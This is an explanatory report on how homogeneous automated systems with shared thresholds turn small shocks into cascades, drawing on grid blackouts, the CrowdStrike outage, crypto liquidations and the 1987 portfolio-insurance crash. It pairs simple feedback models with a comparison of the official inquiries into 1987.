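# How Many Similar Automated Systems Turned a Shock into a Collapse

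## What the episodes have in common and how they are known

Automated systems that share a rule, a setting or a piece of software tend to respond to a disturbance in the same way and at nearly the same moment, and sometimes their joint response does more harm than the disturbance did. On 22 July 2026 a conductor on a 230-kilovolt power line in northern Virginia pulled loose, and protective equipment took the line out of service, as designed. Data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts (MW) switched to their own backup power. The sudden loss of demand raised the grid's voltage, which led data centres drawing another 1,099 MW to switch as well. According to *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*, an article on PJM Inside Lines, the news site of the company that runs the largest grid in the United States, about 3,800 MW left without warning, but operators had supply and demand back within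 limits in nine minutes and the grid was not significantly harmed.

Nothing had gone wrong inside the data centres. An engineer who designs power systems for such buildings, writing in Power Magazine, called each switch to backup "a clean success" and pointed out that thousands had happened at once. Similar episodes have occurred in stock exchanges, cryptocurrency markets, power grids and computer networks. Economists, engineers and regulators have mostly studied them separately, each group with its own records and vocabulary. Comparing them has become more useful now that companies run copies of a single trained AI model on behalf of millions of people.

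### Terms

Forty flats around a courtyard might each have the same make of air conditioner, which starts when the room reaches 26 °C. In this example, a hot afternoon is the *shock*, the initial disturbance. In the episodes below, the shock is bad news, a short circuit or a faulty file. The air conditioners are *homogeneous systems*, many separate systems that share a rule, a setting, software or a trained model, and so tend to respond alike. The 26 °C setting is a *threshold*, the value of a measured signal at which an automated system acts.

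A threshold can also be a number of disturbances. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid standards, found that some data centres had such a rule after an earlier, smaller event in the same part of the grid in July 2024. Three voltage dips within a minute switch the building to backup power, and it stays there until someone reconnects it by hand. According to NERC's *Incident Review*, the first three dips that evening came within 16 seconds of each other. About 1,260 MW of demand disconnected from the grid together on the third dip.

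If the courtyard is open to the wind, the sun warms every room and all forty machines start. The sun is then a *common trigger*, one input that makes many systems fail or act at once without any of them affecting the others. If the courtyard is walled in, each machine blows its waste heat into the enclosed air, which warms the other rooms and starts more machines. This is *feedback*, a process in which each system's response worsens the signal to which the others respond. Machines now start one after another even in flats on the shaded side, which the sun alone would never have warmed to 26 degrees. A sequence like this, in which one response or failure brings on the next, is a *cascade*.

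The difference fits in one line. Let *s* be the shock's own effect on the signal, *n* the number of systems that have acted so far, and *c* the push that each action gives to the signal. Then

signal = *s* + *c* × *n*.

With a common trigger, *c* is zero and the damage stops at the systems the shock itself reaches. If there is feedback, *c* is above zero and the damage can spread further. How far depends on the branching ratio, which is the average amount of new forced action that one unit of forced action sets off.

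A common trigger can be told from feedback by asking whether the later systems would still have acted without the earlier ones. A computer that receives a faulty file crashes whether or not the computer beside it does, but a trading program that sells because prices have fallen might not have sold if other programs had held back. According to the preliminary account, Virginia had both. The line fault was a common trigger for the data centres that disconnected from the grid first, and the high voltage that followed was feedback that caused the others to disconnect.

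A common trigger and a feedback loop are easy to confuse. If a faulty file reaches computers at different times over an hour, the count of crashed machines climbs just as it would in a contagion, although no machine has infected another. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Sending an update to a few machines first limits the damage from a common trigger, but it would not have helped the stock market in 1987. A pause in trading gives people time to break a feedback loop, but it does not repair a computer with a bad file on it.

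### Three questions

Of every episode one can ask how alike the responses were, how fast they came compared with human reaction, and what restart required.

The likeness (*correlation*) among systems that fail together is seldom as simple as identical settings. Systems with different settings can still fail together if all the settings are near the edge of normal operation. After the blackout of Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, an expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found that many generators' protection settings diverged from the rules or did not suit the needs of the grid. In the panel's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the common factors were instead that renewable plants ran in a mode that did not respond to voltage, and that the highest permitted voltage on Spain's main network was close to the voltage at which generators disconnect. Investigators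 therefore need to ask how many systems a single disturbance could push past their thresholds, as well as whether the systems had the same rule or maker.

*Speed* matters because it determines whether a person can intervene. The Iberian grid went from the first recorded generator trip to total collapse in 27 seconds. Operators had equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but they switched it by hand, and about 42 per cent of its capacity was still unconnected a minute before the collapse. Having time to intervene did not prevent the fund losses of August 2007, which built up over days while managers were at their desks. A manager who had time to think could still conclude that selling was prudent.

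*Recovery* varies most between the episodes. The Virginia data centres moved their load back to the grid within half an hour in July 2026, but in July 2024 most of the load stayed off for hours, probably in part because a rule required a manual return. Spain and Portugal needed power stations that can start without outside electricity, and two of those in Portugal started only in the late afternoon, after failed attempts. Restoring the Spanish transmission grid took about two thousand times as long as the collapse.

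### The main episodes

| Episode | Shock | What the systems shared | Common trigger or feedback | Time to the worst point | Time to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock market crash, 19 October 1987 | Several days of falling share prices | Portfolio insurance, a rule to sell as prices fall | Feedback | One trading day | About two years to regain the August 1987 peak |
| Northeast blackout, 14 August 2003 | Power lines in Ohio touching trees | Protective relays that treated heavy load as a short circuit | Feedback | About 7 minutes, after an hour of slower line losses | Hours to four days; longer for full supply in Ontario |
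| Fund losses, August 2007 (**no collapse**) | Probably the rapid sale of one or more large portfolios | Similar stock-picking models and overlapping holdings | Feedback | Three to four days | A day or two, for portfolios that kept their positions |
| Flash crash, 6 May 2010 | A very large automated sell order in a nervous market | Fast trading programs that resold quickly or withdrew | Feedback | About a quarter of an hour | Less than half an hour more |
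| CrowdStrike outage, 19 July 2024 | A faulty update file | The same security software on Windows computers | Common trigger | Within 78 minutes | Hours for many machines; about 11 days to reach 99 per cent |
| Iberian blackout, 28 April 2025 | A fast rise in voltage and a first generator trip | Plants that did not respond to voltage; thresholds near the permitted limit | Feedback | 27 seconds | About 12 hours in Portugal, 15½ in Spain |
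| Cryptocurrency liquidations, 10–11 October 2025 | News of further US tariffs on China | Automatic closing of positions when collateral runs short | Feedback | Under an hour | Partial price rebound within hours; none for traders whose positions had gone |
| Virginia data centres, 22 July 2026 (**no collapse**) | One line fault | Backup controls sensitive to voltage | Both | 36 to 91 seconds | 9 minutes for the grid's balance, 30 for the load |

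Collapse here means that a whole market, grid or service stops working or loses much of its value within a short time. The stock market kept working in August 2007 while one class of funds lost heavily, and the grid around Virginia stayed up.

The durations are less certain than they look, because each depends on which events mark its start and end. The 27 seconds for Iberia run from the first generator trip in the preliminary chronology that ENTSO-E (2025) published eleven days after the blackout. The final report puts the first significant voltage swings at half past ten that morning, two hours before the trip. The 15½ hours end at about four the next morning, when Spain's transmission grid was live again, but Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, counts 99.95 per cent of demand as restored by seven.

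Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reported that the faulty CrowdStrike file was live from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC and that more than eight million devices crashed. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that more than 97 per cent of the company's Windows sensors were online by 24 July and about 99 per cent by 29 July. The company compares one week with another and normally sees a variation of about one per cent, so the 29 July figure is hard to distinguish from full recovery.

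### Kinds of evidence

Each group of episodes is known mainly through one kind of evidence. An economist can use a mathematical *model* to work out when similar responses would make a shock grow, but not whether those conditions held on a given day. An *official inquiry* can gather and reconcile records from rival firms, though the body that mandates it usually has some stake in the answer. Researchers who cannot see a fund's books can apply a simple strategy to past prices and use the losses of this *simulated portfolio* to infer what the real funds were doing. *Account records* show who sold and when, but not why. Some cryptocurrency trading venues record every forced sale on a *public ledger* that anyone can check, though much of the trading happens on exchanges that publish only what they choose. *Equipment logs* record the order of events on a grid to fractions of a second. *Operators'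 reports* on software outages come from the people who know the system best and have the most reason to present it favorably. *Comparisons of remedies* examine markets or restarts with and without a safeguard, but the two usually differ in other ways. In an *experiment*, a researcher can vary one thing at a time, but the setting is artificial. *Field incidents* with AI agents happened in real use, but they are few and nobody designed them to answer a question.

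Even the best of this material leaves gaps. Logs show when a load disconnected but not why, because the reason lies in the settings of equipment that belongs to someone else. NERC had records of the July 2024 voltage dips accurate to the millisecond, but it learned of the counting rule only by talking to the owners of the data centres.

Measurements from two sets of good instruments can also differ. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives PJM's measurements, and Dominion, the local utility, presented its own preliminary findings alongside them. Dominion's two waves of departing load add up to 4,069 MW, but its readings before and after differ by 3,869 MW, and PJM's differ by 3,779 MW. PJM's chart puts the low point of demand at 7:56:45, while Dominion puts the later wave at 7:57:40, almost a minute later, so the table gives a range. These differences don't change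 the main finding, but claims about which response caused which need a common clock when they rest on gaps of a few seconds.

An organisation's interests can also shape its account of an event without making it false. In August PJM said the event had no significant effect on reliability. By November it was asking federal regulators to approve rules on *ride-through*, the ability of a generator or large consumer to stay connected during a brief disturbance. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability as Data Center Demand* (2026) described the same event as a serious threat that operators had managed safely. Both descriptions may be right, since an event can do no damage and still reveal a danger, but an operator that wants new rules has a reason to emphasise the danger. The European panel had some protection against this kind of influence. Experts from two grid operators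 that the blackout had not affected led its 49 members, and its mandate excluded questions of liability.

### A selected sample

The greatest weakness of the evidence is that it comes mostly from disasters, because those are what people investigate. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* explains that European rules require an expert panel to look for root causes once an incident ranks as a blackout on the official scale. Similar systems that took a shock and kept running leave little record, perhaps a line in a maintenance log.

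To learn whether similarity raises the risk of collapse, we also need to count the shocks that did not cause one, and for most of the episodes in the table nobody has counted them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that groups of similar systems are hit by 1,000 shocks, ten of which end in collapse, while mixed groups are hit by 100, one of which ends in collapse. The risk per shock is one per cent in both groups, but similar systems account for ten of the eleven collapses, so someone who looked only at collapses might conclude that similarity is dangerous.

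Power grids come closest to having such a count. PJM (2026), in a presentation on lessons from NERC, cites 26 occasions when the Texas grid lost load after a line fault that the protection had cleared normally. Few people outside the industry have heard of any of them. Even this list is one-sided, because it omits faults after which consumers stayed connected.

The Iberian grid absorbed two shocks earlier on the day of its blackout. Power and frequency swung back and forth shortly after noon and again at about 12:20, and the Spanish and French operators damped the swings both times. These episodes are in the public record because of the blackout that followed; otherwise they would have interested only a few specialists. The panel found that the measures that damped the swings also raised the voltage, though it stayed within its permitted range.

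A handful of famous collapses can therefore establish that a mechanism exists and show in detail how it worked, but not how often it occurs. The two cases in the table that stopped short of collapse did modest damage, but they are useful because we can study what prevented a collapse. The same is true of the two earlier Virginia events, in July 2024 and February 2025, when about 1,500 MW disconnected each time.

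## Models of how similar responses make a shock grow

In Virginia, a first wave of departing demand caused a second wave a little over a third as large, and the sequence ended there. If each wave had been larger than the one before, the sequence would have continued until no sensitive data centres were left on the grid. Which outcome occurs depends on whether the branching ratio, λ, is below or above 1. Economists have worked out the theory mostly for forced selling, where both the action and its effect are easy to quantify, so most of the models here concern markets.

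### The branching ratio

A sale is forced when a rule requires it, whatever the seller thinks the asset is worth. A trader who borrowed to buy shares, for instance, may have to sell some of them if the price falls too far. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, a preprint on cryptocurrency crashes, derives λ for such sales from two quantities. Price impact, *k*, is the effect of selling on the price: a forced sale of *V* dollars lowers the price by the fraction *kV*. The density of forced sales, ρ̃ ("rho tilde"), is the amount of selling that a falling price sets off per unit of relative fall. A sale of *V* therefore forces further sales of ρ̃ × *kV*, and the ratio of the new sales to the old is

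λ = *k*ρ̃.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that selling $100 million lowers the price by 0.5 per cent, and that each fall of 1 per cent forces $120 million of sales. The first $100 million then forces $60 million, which lowers the price by another 0.3 per cent and forces $36 million, and so on. Here λ is 0.6. If *V*₀ is the initial sale, the rounds add up to

*V*₀ + λ*V*₀ + λ²*V*₀ + … = *V*₀/(1 − λ),

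which comes to $250 million. The price falls by 1.25 per cent instead of 0.5.

The total rises steeply as λ approaches 1. At λ = 0.9 the same initial sale grows to $1 billion, and at 0.95 to $2 billion, so an error of 0.05 in λ could make the estimated total wrong by a factor of two. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit, and selling stops only when the positions run out, new buyers arrive or someone closes the market.

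### Where the thresholds lie

Similarity enters the formula through ρ̃. Suppose *k* is unchanged and traders hold $1.2 billion of positions that a falling price would force them to sell. If their thresholds are spread evenly between today's price and 10 per cent below it, each 1 per cent fall forces $120 million of sales, and λ is 0.6 throughout that range. If every trader's threshold is instead 3 per cent below today's price, λ is zero until the price reaches that level. Then they all have to sell at once, and the $1.2 billion of sales lowers the price by another 6 per cent.

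| Fall caused by bad news alone | Final fall, thresholds spread over 10 per cent | Final fall, identical thresholds at 3 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 2% |
| 2.9% | 7.25% | 2.9% |
| 3% | 7.5% | 9% |

Spreading the thresholds lowers λ at the crowded price, but it also moves some of the forced selling closer to today's price, where small shocks can trigger it. The market with identical thresholds therefore looks more stable than the one with spread thresholds until the news gets a tenth of a percentage point worse. So a long record of absorbing small shocks is weak evidence that a group of similar systems is safe.

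A shock grows much less when the thresholds are spread more widely. If they span a range of 30 per cent, λ drops to 0.2, and news worth 3 per cent ends in a fall of 3.75 per cent. Grid engineers relied on the same principle when they spread out the frequencies at which solar inverters disconnect.

### Speed

λ measures how much selling grows from one round to the next, however long a round takes. At λ = 1.2, each round is a fifth larger than the one before, so after sixty rounds the selling is about 56,000 times its original size. An initial sale of $1 million would have grown to $56 billion a round, so the positions would usually run out first. If computers complete a round in one second, the sixty rounds take a minute. If a round takes an hour, because a broker has to telephone each borrower and ask for more cash, they take sixty hours, including two nights in which people can find money,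 talk to their lenders or decide to close the exchange.

Speed can also raise λ itself, because the effect of a sale on the price depends on who is there to buy. The selling programs of 1987 needed buyers at once, while investors who like to buy after a fall usually take longer to decide. Hayne Leland, a finance professor at Berkeley, discusses this mismatch in *Leverage, Forced Asset Sales, and Market Stability* (2011), a review for the British government's Foresight project on computer trading. Suppose $100 million of sales lowers the price by 0.5 per cent if spread over a day but by 2 per cent if it all arrives within a minute. With the same traders and thresholds, λ goes from 0.6 to 2.4.

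### Selling that others cannot see

Buyers may also be missing because they did not know they would be needed. Grossman (1987) gave this explanation in *An Analysis of the Implications for Stock and Futures Price Volatility*, two months before the October crash. He examined portfolio insurance, a selling rule that investors use to protect themselves against falling prices. They can instead buy a put option, a contract that guarantees a minimum selling price. When many people want protection, put options become expensive, and anyone can see from their price that a fall would bring heavy selling. A selling rule inside a computer gives much the same protection but has no price for others to observe.

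In Grossman's model, the investors who might buy in a slump have to set money aside beforehand. A pension fund that has put its cash into mortgages cannot get it out in an afternoon. Suppose half the time nobody uses insurance and half the time most investors do. The potential buyers cannot tell which, so they set aside an average amount. The money lies idle if nobody is insured and is too little if most investors are. Each new user of the rule adds to ρ̃, but the potential buyers don't notice, so they set aside no extra money to keep *k* down.

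The users also don't know how many others have the same plan. Each plans to sell at a certain price, assuming there will still be buyers then, but if enough of them do this, their combined selling pushes the price below that level before they can finish.

Grossman did not claim that insurance had already made prices more volatile. He thought traders could learn how common it was by watching prices, provided its use changed slowly. He also suggested that exchanges publish the total of sell orders waiting below the current price, which would amount to publishing part of ρ̃. He published the paper in a journal in 1988, after the crash.

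Buyers who have money may still hold back if they mistake forced selling for bad news. Gennotte and Leland (1990) use this idea in *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes* to explain why prices fell so far in the 1987 crash when portfolio insurers sold relatively little. The insurers sold about $6 billion of shares and futures on 19 October, less than 0.2 per cent of the market's value, and the market fell by about 20 per cent. Leland calculates in the Foresight review that a sale of this size should lower prices by about 0.012 per cent in a standard model, where investors have a fixed view of what shares are worth.

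Real investors do not have fixed views. Some know more than others about companies' prospects, so a falling price is itself a reason to suspect that somebody has learned something bad. A much simplified version of the argument shows what this does to *k*. Let a sale lower the price directly by *d*, and let onlookers reduce their own estimate of the shares' value by a fraction *m* of whatever fall they see. Then

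total fall = *d* + *m* × total fall = *d*/(1 − *m*).

Misreading doubles the effect of the sale if *m* is 0.5 and makes it a hundred times as large if *m* is 0.99. Gennotte and Leland's own model is more complex, but in one worked example selling moved the price almost 99 per cent less when buyers knew that the selling was forced.

Gennotte and Leland's model can also produce a sudden drop in price. A lower price normally attracts buyers, but if insured investors sell as the price falls, and others take the fall as bad news, total demand may shrink. There can then be a range of prices at which the market cannot settle, and a slightly larger supply of shares sends the price straight to a much lower level. They found that this could happen "even with relatively little hedging".

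Leland supports the argument with an example from one year after the crash, when the Japanese government sold more than $24 billion of shares in the telephone company NTT in a single day. This was about four times what the insurers had sold, but it had almost no effect on the price. Everyone knew that the government was selling in order to privatise the company. But the government had also announced the sale in advance, which gave buyers time to raise money, so the example fits Grossman's explanation equally well. Leland also had an interest in the question, because his firm, Leland O'Brien Rubinstein, was the largest provider of portfolio insurance in 1987. His theory puts much of the blame on ignorance of the selling, which leaves portfolio insurance less to blame than if the selling alone were at fault.

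The two explanations imply different recoveries. If buyers only lacked ready money, prices should recover within days as it arrives. If buyers mistook the fall for bad news, prices should stay low until they learn otherwise. Leland points out that the market did not rebound in the days after the crash, which supports the second explanation, although prices would also have stayed low if shares had been overpriced before. In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) offer another explanation of how modest selling can move prices so far. They measure sales relative to the pace of each market, counting time in market events instead of seconds. The size of the fall alone cannot show which of these explanations is right.

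### When the buyers must sell

High trading costs normally slow a fall in prices. According to *Market opacity and fragility* (2025), traders who want to deal at once hold back when doing so becomes expensive, while professional buyers and sellers step in because trading becomes more profitable for them. This stops working in a crash, because forced sellers cannot wait for better terms and the professionals may be in financial trouble themselves, since they usually trade with borrowed money.

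*Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2007; published in a journal in 2009) analyses how losses and forced sales reinforce each other. For example, a dealer whose lender demands a 10 per cent margin might hold $100 million of shares, $10 million of it paid for with the dealer's own money. If the shares fall by 1 per cent, the dealer loses $1 million. The remaining $9 million supports a holding of only $90 million, but the shares are now worth $99 million, so the dealer must sell $9 million of them. The sale lowers the price and causes new losses, in a cycle called a loss spiral.

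The lender might also raise the margin to 15 per cent if the shares are now hard to sell, because a loan secured on them is riskier. The dealer's $9 million then supports only $60 million of shares, and the forced sale grows from $9 million to $39 million. Brunnermeier and Pedersen call this process a margin spiral. Dealers' losses make the market less liquid, which leads to higher margins and further limits how much dealers can trade.

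Both factors of λ rise during such a spiral. Dealers who used to absorb sales stop buying, which raises *k*, and their own positions add to ρ̃. λ might be well below 1 in the morning and above 1 by noon, so a measurement from calm times can be badly misleading. If the dealers' lenders set margins by similar formulas, they will demand more cash from all the dealers at the same time, even if the dealers own different shares.

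### Safe alone, dangerous together

A common trigger alone can also bring down systems with similar holdings at the same time. Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) studied this in models of banks in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*. A bank that spreads its money over many assets is less likely to fail, but if all banks spread their money in the same way, the risk that many of them fail at once can go up.

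In an invented example, there are two banks and two kinds of loan, to farms and to shops. Bad years for one kind of loan are independent of bad years for the other. Each year, each kind has an 8 per cent chance of losing 30 per cent of its value and a 2 per cent chance of losing 80 per cent. A bank fails if it loses more than 20 per cent of its assets.

| | One bank lends to farms, the other to shops | Both banks lend half to each |
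|---|---|---|
| A given bank fails | 10% | 4.6% |
| At least one bank fails | 19% | 4.6% |
| Both banks fail | 1% | 4.6% |

A bank that holds only one kind of loan fails in any bad year for that kind. If it splits its loans equally between two kinds, it survives a 30 per cent loss on one, because it loses only 15 per cent overall. It then fails only if one kind loses 80 per cent or both lose 30 per cent. No other mix makes a single bank safer, but two banks that both choose it always fail together, and the chance that both fail is more than four times as high as with separate portfolios.

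The banks should mix their loans if a double failure costs only twice as much as a single one, and keep separate portfolios only if it costs more than five times as much. A ratio that high is conceivable in banking, because after a single failure the surviving bank can take over the failed one's customers. But the model does not include an estimate of the ratio, and there is no reason to expect it to be the same in a power grid or a computer network.

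With more than two assets, the choice is less stark, because each bank can spread its risk over a different selection. In Beale and colleagues' models, the expected cost of multiple failures depended largely on how much risk the banks carried and how much they differed from each other. They suggest that regulators could reward banks for diversifying in different ways, which might reduce the need for additional capital.

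### The price and limits of diversity

Diversity has drawbacks even in this example. With separate portfolios, the two banks have more than twice as many failures over the years, so the owners and customers of each would have good reason to prefer a mixed portfolio. Outside finance, an operator that runs five different control programs has to test and repair all five. Grossman thought that hedging rules were useful and that, even if they made prices more volatile, that alone would not justify regulating them.

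Diversity does not always prevent a cascade either. Suppose each running machine in the walled courtyard with forty air conditioners warms the air by 0.1 °C, and the machines' settings range from 26.0 °C to 29.9 °C in steps of 0.1 °C. On an afternoon of exactly 26 °C, the first machine starts and warms the air to 26.1 °C, which starts the next, and so on until all forty are running. If every machine had been set to 28 °C, none would have started. There are ten thresholds per degree and each machine adds a tenth of a degree, so λ is exactly 1. If the settings were 0.2 °C apart, λ would be 0.5 and only the first machine would start.

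In *Liquidity and Market Crashes*, Huang and Wang (2008) model a market where for every trader who needs to sell, another needs to buy. If they all traded at the same time, their orders would cancel out. But staying in the market all the time is costly, so they trade at different times, and sometimes sellers arrive without enough buyers. They show that the resulting imbalance can be large enough to crash the market without any shock that affects everyone.

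### What the models leave open

Only measurement can show whether λ came near 1 in a real crash. Garcia Seuma tested the branching model on seven cryptocurrency crashes between 2022 and 2025. If λ before a crash determined how far the selling would grow, severity should have risen with 1/(1 − λ). It did not in a sample of 157 price moves, although he estimated from simulations that the test had about a 96 per cent chance of detecting such a relation. He also found that λ was not reliably higher before the crashes than before similar declines that were not followed by a crash. One reason may be that *k* and ρ̃ tended to move in opposite directions, so their product changed less than either of them. The preprint has a single author, and for most of the crashes he had to estimate ρ̃ from total open positions, without knowing where the thresholds lay. His results suggest that λ measured before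 a crash is a poor warning, but they do not rule out feedback during the crash.

Inferring λ from the outcome is no easier. A total of $1 billion in sales could come from an initial $100 million with λ at 0.9, or from an initial $800 million with λ at 0.2. Feedback accounts for $900 million of the sales in the first case and $200 million in the second. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator needs a record of which sales the falling price forced. Garcia Seuma had such a record for one exchange in October 2025 and estimated λ there at roughly 0.1 to 0.2, but the record does not cover sales that the same fall in price forced on other exchanges.

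## Official inquiries into portfolio insurance and the 1987 crash

The inquiries into the crash of October 1987 had something close to a record of forced sales, because the futures exchange in Chicago timed its trades to the minute and regulators asked the largest firms which of their sales had come from a program. Within four months, three official bodies had studied this material and reached different conclusions. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), known as the Brady Commission, concluded that portfolio insurers played a central part in the crash. David Ruder, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, told the Senate in *Testimony of David S. Ruder Concerning the October Market Break* (1988) that futures selling was a significant factor but not the "sole cause". Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC),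 which regulates futures, argued in *Final Report on Stock Index Futures and Cash Market Activity During October* (1988) that the selling had not set off a cascade.

### Copying a put option

An investor who owns shares and a put option loses money only until prices fall to the level that the option guarantees. Portfolio insurance imitates this result without the option. The fund keeps nearly all its money in shares while prices are far above the chosen minimum, moves into cash as prices approach it, and holds almost no shares once they reach it. A computer model calculates the mix for each price. The fund therefore sells as prices fall and buys back as they rise. A former member of the Brady Commission's staff explains in stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash* that this strategy costs less than a real put as long as prices swing less than option sellers expect.

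Most portfolio insurers sold index futures instead of their clients' shares. These are contracts whose value follows a share index, so the seller gains when the index falls. Trading them was faster and cheaper than trading hundreds of shares, and several of the largest portfolio insurance firms had no access to their clients' shares.

If a fund has $100 million in shares and no futures, a 10 per cent fall in prices leaves it with $90 million. According to the Brady Commission, a typical model called for sales of more than 20 per cent of a portfolio after such a fall. If the fund sells futures on $20 million of shares, it still owns every share, but a further fall hurts it only as much as if it owned $70 million. If prices drop by another 10 per cent, the shares lose $9 million and the futures gain $2 million, so the fund has $83 million instead of $81 million. If prices rise by 10 per cent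 instead, the protection costs the fund $2 million, leaving it with $97 million instead of $99 million.

In practice the program sells in small steps as prices fall. It depends on somebody buying the futures at close to the going price, which is a reasonable assumption for one fund but less so for many funds with similar models.

### From Chicago to New York

The futures traded in Chicago and the shares in New York. Index arbitrage, which profits from differences between the two prices, connected them. A future should cost as much as the shares in the index, plus the interest on the money needed to hold them, minus the dividends they pay:

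fair futures price = index + interest − dividends.

Suppose the index stands at 280 and interest less dividends comes to 2 points, so the fair price of the future is 282. Insurers then sell so many futures that the price drops to 276. An arbitrageur can buy the future at 276 and sell the shares at 280. Because the future pays out at the level of the index when it expires, the arbitrageur keeps the 4-point gap, plus the 2 points of interest net of dividends, whether prices rise or fall.

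Each such trade raises the price of futures a little and lowers the price of shares, until the gap closes. The arbitrageur moves the insurers' selling from Chicago to New York without adding any net selling or taking a view on the market. The New York Stock Exchange had an electronic system called DOT that could send orders for a whole basket of shares at once.

Portfolio insurance and arbitrage could together form a loop. When share prices fall, portfolio insurers sell futures, arbitrageurs respond by selling shares, and the lower share prices lead the insurers to sell more futures. People at the time called this the cascade theory.

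### From 14 to 20 October

The fall began on Wednesday 14 October. The government announced a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than traders had expected, and members of a congressional committee proposed ending tax benefits for corporate takeovers. Portfolio insurers sold more on each of the next three trading days.

| Day | Change in the Dow Jones index, points | Insurers' futures sales (Brady Commission) | Institutional hedgers' share of S&P 500 futures sales (CFTC) | Arbitrageurs' share of New York share sales (CFTC) |
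|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wed 14 October | −95 | $530 million | 3% | 13% |
| Thu 15 October | −58 | $965 million | 6% | 6% |
| Fri 16 October | −108 | $2.1 billion | 10% | 11% |
| Mon 19 October | −508 | $4 billion | 20% | 6% |
| Tue 20 October | +102 | $1.75 billion by 12:15 | 30% | 0.4% |

By Friday's close the market had fallen by about 10 per cent in three days. Funds using portfolio insurance held $60 billion to $90 billion in shares, and after that fall their formulas required them to sell at least $12 billion. They had sold less than $4 billion, so at least $8 billion of sales was still due on Monday morning, even if prices fell no further. Over the weekend, one fund's adviser told it to sell 70 per cent of its remaining shares.

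Other traders knew roughly how the formulas worked and could see that the insurers were behind on their selling, so they could sell first and hope to buy back at a lower price. Grossman had worried that buyers would not know how much selling to expect, and by that weekend many still did not, although some sellers did. Financial History (2018) describes a team of bargain hunters who spent their entire $200 million on Monday without knowing how many sell orders were coming.

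Before New York opened on Monday, DOT held almost $500 million of sell orders, about half of them from arbitrageurs. Prices dropped, then recovered for an hour. From about 11:40, selling by portfolio insurers ended the recovery. By two o'clock they had sold another $1.3 billion of futures and $900 million of shares, and the Dow had fallen almost 9 per cent more. One institution sold shares in thirteen batches of nearly $100 million each.

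After two o'clock DOT was so slow that arbitrageurs could not tell what price their shares would sell for, and some stopped trading. The futures market lost an important group of buyers, and futures prices fell far below share prices. The Brady Commission thought this gap also discouraged buyers in New York, because shares looked expensive compared with futures. The Dow lost almost 300 points in the last hour and a quarter.

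Over the whole day, portfolio insurers sold about $4 billion of futures and just under $2 billion of shares. Three firms sold $2.8 billion of the futures, and three firms sold the shares. A single insurer sold $1.7 billion. Portfolio insurance in 1987 thus consisted of a few very large programs.

On Tuesday, after the Federal Reserve promised to supply the financial system with cash, the Dow rose by almost 200 points in the first hour. Then the portfolio insurers sold again. Futures fell by 27 per cent between ten o'clock and 12:15, when the Chicago exchange suspended trading. Most insurers could no longer sell, and the Dow gained 125 points in 45 minutes. After the futures market reopened, they resumed selling and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour.

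The suspension of futures trading is the closest thing in the record to a comparison of the market with and without the programs. It supports the view that portfolio insurers' selling pushed share prices down, and it strengthened the case for the trading halts that exchanges later adopted. But it lasted less than an hour, on a day when large companies were announcing that they would buy back their own shares. It also hid the low futures price that had been worrying buyers.

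### One set of trades, several conclusions

Some of the disagreement comes from how each body counted. The Brady Commission attributed over 40 per cent of Monday's futures volume to insurers, while the CFTC attributed 20 per cent to institutional hedgers. The commission excluded floor traders dealing for themselves, who made up about half the market. The insurers' 34,500 contracts were about 21 per cent of all 162,000 traded.

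The measured share of program selling depends even more on the length of the interval. The SEC and the CFTC jointly surveyed twelve brokers and four investment managers. On Monday arbitrage made up 6 per cent of all New York share sales, or 9 per cent for companies in the S&P 500 index. Arbitrage, insurance and other program sales together made up 21 per cent for those companies. But Ruder told the Senate that between one and two o'clock insurance and arbitrage alone accounted for more than 40 per cent, and in three ten-minute periods for more than 60 per cent.

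The CFTC staff compared the timing of sales and prices in half-hour intervals, because the recorded times were not precise enough for shorter ones. They found that the futures price was not at its weakest when portfolio insurers sold most, and that arbitrage declined significantly after two o'clock, although share prices kept falling. These findings are fair evidence against the idea that a steady loop ran all day. But half-hour data could miss a loop that takes five minutes, because it can run six times within one interval. The decline in arbitrage also fits the Brady Commission's account, in which prices fell faster that afternoon because the stock and futures markets were no longer linked.

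The staff also argued that stale prices made futures look cheaper than they were. Many shares had not opened on Monday morning, so the index still contained their Friday prices, and at ten o'clock futures seemed 10 to 12 points too cheap. When the staff built a substitute index from shares that were trading almost continuously, the gap nearly vanished. A Chicago Mercantile Exchange inquiry interpreted the opening the same way in its *Final Report* (1988). If futures were not really cheap, arbitrageurs had no reason to sell shares, and the cascade lacked its first step.

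However, the arbitrageurs did sell. In the CFTC's figures, they accounted for 12 per cent of trading in the first half-hour and 16 per cent in the second, the highest figure of the day. The Brady Commission explains that they sold shares because of the false gap, found that they had received less than they expected, and hurried to buy futures, which set off the late-morning recovery. Correcting the measurement error shows that futures were not leading shares down that morning, but it does not show that arbitrage had no effect on share prices.

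The CFTC staff also pointed out that arbitrage programs sold 38 million shares, while other programs sold 52 million. However, about 40 million of those 52 million were portfolio insurance sales that funds made directly in New York. This is evidence against arbitrage as the main channel, but it is consistent with feedback, since a fund that sells shares because prices have fallen puts pressure on share prices without an arbitrageur.

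The staff's best evidence came from interviews with fund managers, several of whom had overruled their models. One stopped selling futures at about noon on Monday because they were too cheap. A large pension fund ended its insurance program, though it later told its manager to keep selling until half the portfolio had protection. Another fund sold as planned on Monday and bought futures the next day. At the firm of Hayne Leland, who had helped to invent portfolio insurance, the trader fell behind on the sales the formula called for. He told Leland that "the market would go to zero" if he caught up, according to Financial History, and Leland told him not to try. Because the fall took hours, people had time to intervene, which made the programs slower and less alike than their formulas.

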